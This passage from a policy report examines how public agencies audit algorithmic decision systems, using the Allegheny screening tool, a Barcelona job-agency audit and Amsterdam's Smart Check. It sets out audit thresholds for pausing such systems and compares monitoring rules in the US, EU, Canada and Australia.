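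These findings can all be true because the studies use different counterfactuals. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare staff using the tool with staff before it existed, which bears on whether the county should have adopted it. Stapleton and colleagues compare staff using the tool with the tool alone, which bears on whether the county could safely remove the screeners. Together, the studies suggest that staff using the tool did better than either staff or the tool alone.

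The favourable result warrants caution. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county. Their estimate that the gap in removals from home narrowed by 1.7 points (48%) is only weakly significant. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* gives a 73% reduction, but that figure comes from an earlier version of the study.

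A gap can also narrow because the better-off group is doing worse. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), an earlier independent evaluation, found that the gap in opened cases closed partly because the county opened more cases on White children. Rittenhouse and colleagues checked for this by counting investigations that led to no removal within six months. As a share of all reports, these fell from 42.8% to 41.2% for Black children and from 37.0% to 35.6% for White children, but they rose among the highest-scoring reports. Whether that rise is harmful depends on whether an investigation helps a family that keeps its child.

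The tool's score draws on records of contact with the courts, jail and other county systems. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) relays a deeper concern, that appearing in records of public programmes indicates poverty more than danger. A review by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) objected that some of the tool's indicators cast "permanent suspicion" on families, according to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023).

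Comparing the scores with child removals can't show whether the system caused harm, because removal is also an official decision and may be biased against the same families. Hospital injury records are a better measure because child protection staff don't write them. The Colorado trial and the threshold study both used health outcomes and found fewer injuries, which is fairly good evidence that some of these investigations protect children.

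Even so, poorer families may bear more of the harm. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) covered more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. It found that risk tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children but increased them among poorer children.

### Seven stages at a Barcelona job agency

When a system has several stages and nobody withheld it from anyone, researchers can still find where a disparity appears, though not always why. *Applied and Filtered*, the audit of a public employment agency, covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy at Barcelona Activa between September 2017 and September 2022. The work passes through seven stages:

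1. An employer sends in a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform.
5. TalentClue returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst picks a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and chooses.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be chance. An audit of the final result would have stopped there. The gaps appear at the shortlist:

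| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Jobs paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Jobs paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of the shortlist. This drop came after the matching, which suggests that the analysts caused it. But TalentClue also ranks its results, and an analyst may read only the top of the list, so the ranking may have contributed. The data didn't include candidates' skills or experience, so some of the difference may reflect who was qualified.

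Other disparities could have begun earlier. The data contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people that age make up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, an age filter may have excluded them, or somebody may have removed them from the dataset before the auditors saw it.

The trend over time is just as hard to attribute. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no recorded change to the system. But the overall rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%. Halving both sexes' rates would by itself cut the gap to about 3.3 points.

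The auditors concluded that their data couldn't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. Barcelona Activa kept no record of the keywords and filters its analysts used, though they could filter by sex and age. It didn't know which profiles TalentClue had left out, the vendor wouldn't disclose how the matching worked, and employers didn't report whom they rejected. If the agency had logged each search and the ranked list it returned, the auditors could at least have checked whether women with similar profiles were ranked lower and, if not, whether analysts passed over them.

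## Acting on the indicators

An indicator protects people only if a bad result obliges a particular person to act. From 2016, Australian tribunal members repeatedly ruled that averaged income could not prove a Robodebt debt. The rulings were good early evidence, but nobody in the department had to act on them, and the government kept using the method until November 2019.

### The parts of a working rule

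The invented office could write a rule like this before it switches its system on:

| Part | The office's version |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Staff picking claims by hand stop 1,000 a year, 900 of them wrongly |
| Threshold | More than 30% wrong in an audit of 400 stopped claims |
| Owner | The head of payments, by name |
| Deadline | Five working days from the audit result |
| Power to suspend | The owner can pause the stops without asking anyone. If the owner does nothing by the deadline, payments restart |
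| Publication | The rule before launch, then every audit result and what the owner did about it |

The office has to measure the baseline before launch, because staff stop picking claims by hand once the system arrives. The baseline can't serve as the threshold, though, because the system is wrong less often than staff were. A rule of "no worse than staff" would never pause it, even though it wrongly stops payments to more than four times as many people. The 30% threshold is based on the view that the office can't justify cutting off people's income if it is wrong more than three times in ten, whoever picked the claims. A pause should therefore let flagged people keep their money while staff check their claims, rather than return the office to the old method.

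The office should set the threshold before launch because officials who have already seen a result can usually find a reason to accept it. DWP called a disparity "notable" if it fell outside a set range, but had no rule for what to do next, and it kept its advances model running despite several notable results.

The deadline and the automatic restart deal with delay. HMRC was counting the entitled families whose Child Benefit it had suspended, yet it opened about 18,200 enquiries before it realised something was wrong. The power to suspend the system is of little use if the owner needs permission from managers who have already budgeted for the savings.

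### False alarms and slow detection

The invented office would fail its first audit, since about 320 of the 400 stops would be wrong. Rules like this are harder to apply to a system close to the threshold. If 25% of all stops are wrong, the error rate in an audit of 400 will still exceed 30% about one time in 100. If 35% are wrong, it will exceed 30% in 98% of audits. If exactly 30% are wrong, the system is about equally likely to pass or fail.

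Timing matters more. Suppose the office repairs its system so that only 20% of its stops are wrong, and then a software update raises the share to 40%. The office still stops 5,000 claims a year, or about 417 a month, and can make about 400 re-decisions a year. The table shows three ways to spread them, each with the 30% threshold.

| | One audit of 400 | Four audits of 100 | Twelve audits of 33 |
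|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a needless pause during a year at 20% wrong | Almost nil | 2% | 74% |
| Chance that one audit detects a rise to 40% | Almost 100% | 98% | 91% |
| Extra wrong stops before the pause, if the fault starts just after an audit | 1,000 | 260 | 90 |

The yearly audit is very reliable but finds the fault far too late. The monthly audits catch it quickly, but in three years out of four they would also pause a system that was working as well as usual, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

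The office can avoid most of this trade-off by checking a second sample before pausing the system. When a monthly sample of 33 exceeds the threshold, the office immediately re-decides another 100 claims, and pauses the system only if more than 30% of those were also wrong. This reduces the chance of a needless pause to below 1% a year. If the second sample took five people a week, the fault would cause about 110 extra wrong stops. In a normal year, false alarms would add about 130 re-decisions to the 400 from the monthly samples, which seems worthwhile.

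### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud algorithm unusually thoroughly and then stopped it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describe what happened. The city gave the journalists the model and, because it could not legally share the real data, ran their tests on that data itself.

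Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine learning model that would make this first selection instead of caseworkers. It was meant to send fewer people to investigators and be right about them more often. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

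The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. A score above 0.56 flagged the application for an investigator. The city explained in *Researchworthiness*, its public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, that one employee would check whether the flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

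The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the model, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, did not. The city dropped some variables, including age, in response to the council's objections, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that the model was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

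#### Testing and reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch relative to Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
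| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, but harder on everyone else by every other measure. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

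That is a humane reason, but the measure has a flaw. By these figures, about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants had done nothing wrong. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 26% of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 35% of the non-Dutch ones.

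The model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city then tested its caseworkers as well, which agencies rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. An invented set of 1,000 cases shows how this can work:

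| | Past cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, error found | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, no error | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |
| Western, error found | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, no error | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 45% of the Western ones contain an error. After weighting, the share is 51% in both groups, so the model can no longer improve its predictions by using traits that merely correlate with nationality.

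Reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model looked 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew. The gap between parents and people without children, which the city had not checked, also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one group might not help migrant women, for example.

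#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a pilot, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register entry, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

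The extra flags probably arose because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had normally referred about 7% of people for investigation. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but the weights calculated from past investigations may not have suited new applicants, who were a different mix of people.

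Chance may also have played a part. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If both rates were twice as high, the figure would be about one time in 30.

Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the older process entirely, so the city could not compare the two for bias on the same files. The register entry fits the Lighthouse Reports account better, because it describes staff checking the model's choices rather than making their own first. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with its earlier figures for caseworkers.

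In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. Paul de Koning, who managed it, had wanted about 12 more months of testing, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

#### A success of testing?

People who worked on Smart Check can fairly say that the safeguards worked. Amsterdam measured its baseline, looked for bias in live use, and stopped within eight months, whereas Robodebt ran for four years. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI should meet a higher standard than caseworkers do. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has repeatedly put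 it off.

De Zwart argues that the city should not judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, however well it tests the model. He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, heard of the project only in the month the city planned to start the pilot. She thought the money might have paid for staff to contact people in person. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened.

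Amsterdam's first test exposed the original model's bias without affecting any applicant's welfare. The city could have tested the reweighted model the same way on new applications in 2023, and it would probably have found the reversed bias before anyone faced an investigation. The live pilot therefore looks premature, even if the idea was worth trying. The council's figure of 3% doesn't rule out the idea, because investigators also look for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt later. But the people the model's errors would affect had rejected the idea, and a good test result would not have resolved their objections.

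In its register entry, the city promised close monitoring but published no figure at which it would stop, though a working rule needs one. The decision therefore depended on what a politician could defend. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use. It still lists fairer treatment and better accuracy among the advantages and does not report the pilot's results.

### What the rules require after launch

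In the United States, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (memorandum M-25-21, 2025) sets minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. Agencies must monitor these systems for adverse effects, offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and stop using any system that doesn't comply. Their impact assessments must compare the AI with existing processes as a baseline, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. But the memo sets no numerical thresholds. Agencies need a plan for when a system is not performing "at an appropriate level", and each agency decides what that level is.

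The memo also leaves several ways out:

- **Definition.** It excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, which describes the logic of MiDAS and Robodebt.
- **Pilots.** Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although people should be able to opt out where possible. A federal version of Smart Check might have qualified.
- **Waivers.** The chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

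The EU's AI Act comes closer to a stopping rule. Under Article 26, a public body that uses a high-risk system must monitor it. If the body has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. The supplier of the invented office's system would know about the 5,000 flags. But unless the office found out and told the supplier, the supplier would not learn that 4,000 of the people flagged were entitled. For benefit systems, the 2026 amendment delays these duties, along with the duty to report incidents, until December 2027 at the earliest.

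Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, including rule-based ones, so it would apply to a Canadian system like Robodebt. Departments must assess a system's impact before launch, monitor its outcomes on a schedule, tell people how to challenge decisions, and publish information on how well the system meets the programme's objectives. If the objective is to save money, though, a department could arguably meet the publication requirement by reporting how much the system saved.

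Australia's standard for government AI requires agencies to monitor their systems but only recommends that they set up alerts. Agencies "must" test periodically, track error rates and performance against predefined metrics, and look for recurring harms and for groups missing from the system's users (*Statement 38*). They "should" also decide which results raise an alert and who receives it (*Statement 37*). An agency could therefore do all the compulsory monitoring without deciding which results would be bad enough to act on.

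### Whether US agencies comply

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make high-impact systems comply with the memo or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies did. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact systems and withdrew four others from use. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two high-impact systems. Homeland Security and Justice, which run many of the most sensitive systems, had not published updated lists.

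The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft Copilot tools. These changes may well be right, since an office assistant rarely decides anyone's rights, but every duty depends on the classification. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact systems, and in September its inspector general called for better classification of such systems, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In August, the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026).

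*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tabulation of the agencies' own entries, counts 445 high-impact systems. Agencies report established monitoring for 40 of them and an established appeal process for 16. They give no answer on either for about 71%. These figures don't prove a breach, because the count seems to include systems that agencies haven't deployed. Even so, agencies have publicly reported an appeal process for very few of the systems they consider most consequential.

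### Why monitoring is hard

Some of the delay has practical causes. For their March 2026 review for NIST, Rao and colleagues held three workshops with more than 250 participants and read 87 papers. Participants said they lacked money, qualified staff, reliable correct answers to check a system against, agreed baselines, and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. One reported waiting months for permission to do field studies that were officially exempt from review. Others saw little incentive to report incidents, since disclosure mostly hurts whoever discloses. Another asked who could act on a problem if one were found.

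The review collects experts' complaints but doesn't measure how common each problem is. It also concentrates on generative AI, and a question put to a chatbot may have no agreed correct answer. Errors are easier to identify in a benefit office, because the law usually determines whether someone was entitled to £500 in March, and a careful caseworker can find out. Deciding who can act is also much simpler inside a single office than among a model developer, a software vendor and a customer.

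### Objections

#### Cost

Agencies under pressure to cut staff may not have people to spare for audits. A technology official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

Audits are cheap compared with the systems, though. At two hours each and £25 an hour, 400 re-decisions a year cost £20,000, while the invented office spends £3 million a year running its system. Small agencies need fewer re-decisions; a council that stops 200 claims a year could re-decide 100 of them and estimate its error rate to within about 7 percentage points. Checking every flag is much more expensive. That expense is a reason to raise fewer flags, but it doesn't justify stopping payments on flags that nobody has checked.

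#### Fraudsters learning from published data

The fear that fraudsters will learn from published data can justify keeping a model's exact features and cut-offs secret, but it doesn't justify withholding the hit rate of a model such as DWP's advances model. M-25-21 takes roughly the same approach to code, which agencies should publish where practicable unless doing so would put their operations at risk.

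The miss rate is awkward to publish because if the office announces that it fails to flag half of the people who aren't entitled, some may decide to claim anyway. Neither supporters nor opponents of publication seem to have much evidence about whether fraudsters study official statistics. The office could give its miss rate to an ombudsman, or publish it a year late, and still publish the number of wrong stops promptly. Amsterdam went much further and disclosed the 15 characteristics its model used and versions of the model itself. The pilot was too short to show whether applicants would have exploited them, but it is hard to see how someone could change whether he had claimed welfare before.

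#### Measures that become targets

Participants in the NIST workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the idea that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control behaviour. It applies to the office's rule. Suppose that 3,600 of the 4,000 entitled people don't answer the letter in time, and the office records them as having withdrawn their claims. The list of stopped claims shrinks to 1,400, of which 400, or 29%, are wrong. The office passes its audit, although all 4,000 people are still without their money.

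The SNAP error rate has the same weakness on a much larger scale, since it can reward states for refusing households with complicated incomes. In both cases the agency can improve the number by removing people from the group that auditors sample.

The office can close this gap by defining the population as everyone whose payments ended, whatever the recorded reason. Someone outside the office should draw the sample and re-decide the cases, because a manager whose system is about to be paused is poorly placed to judge which decisions were wrong. The office should also set limits on a second measure, such as the number of people who have waited more than 60 days for a decision. Otherwise it could lower its error rate by leaving difficult cases open. Staff will still find ways around some of these checks, so the auditors should occasionally change what they examine, without notice.
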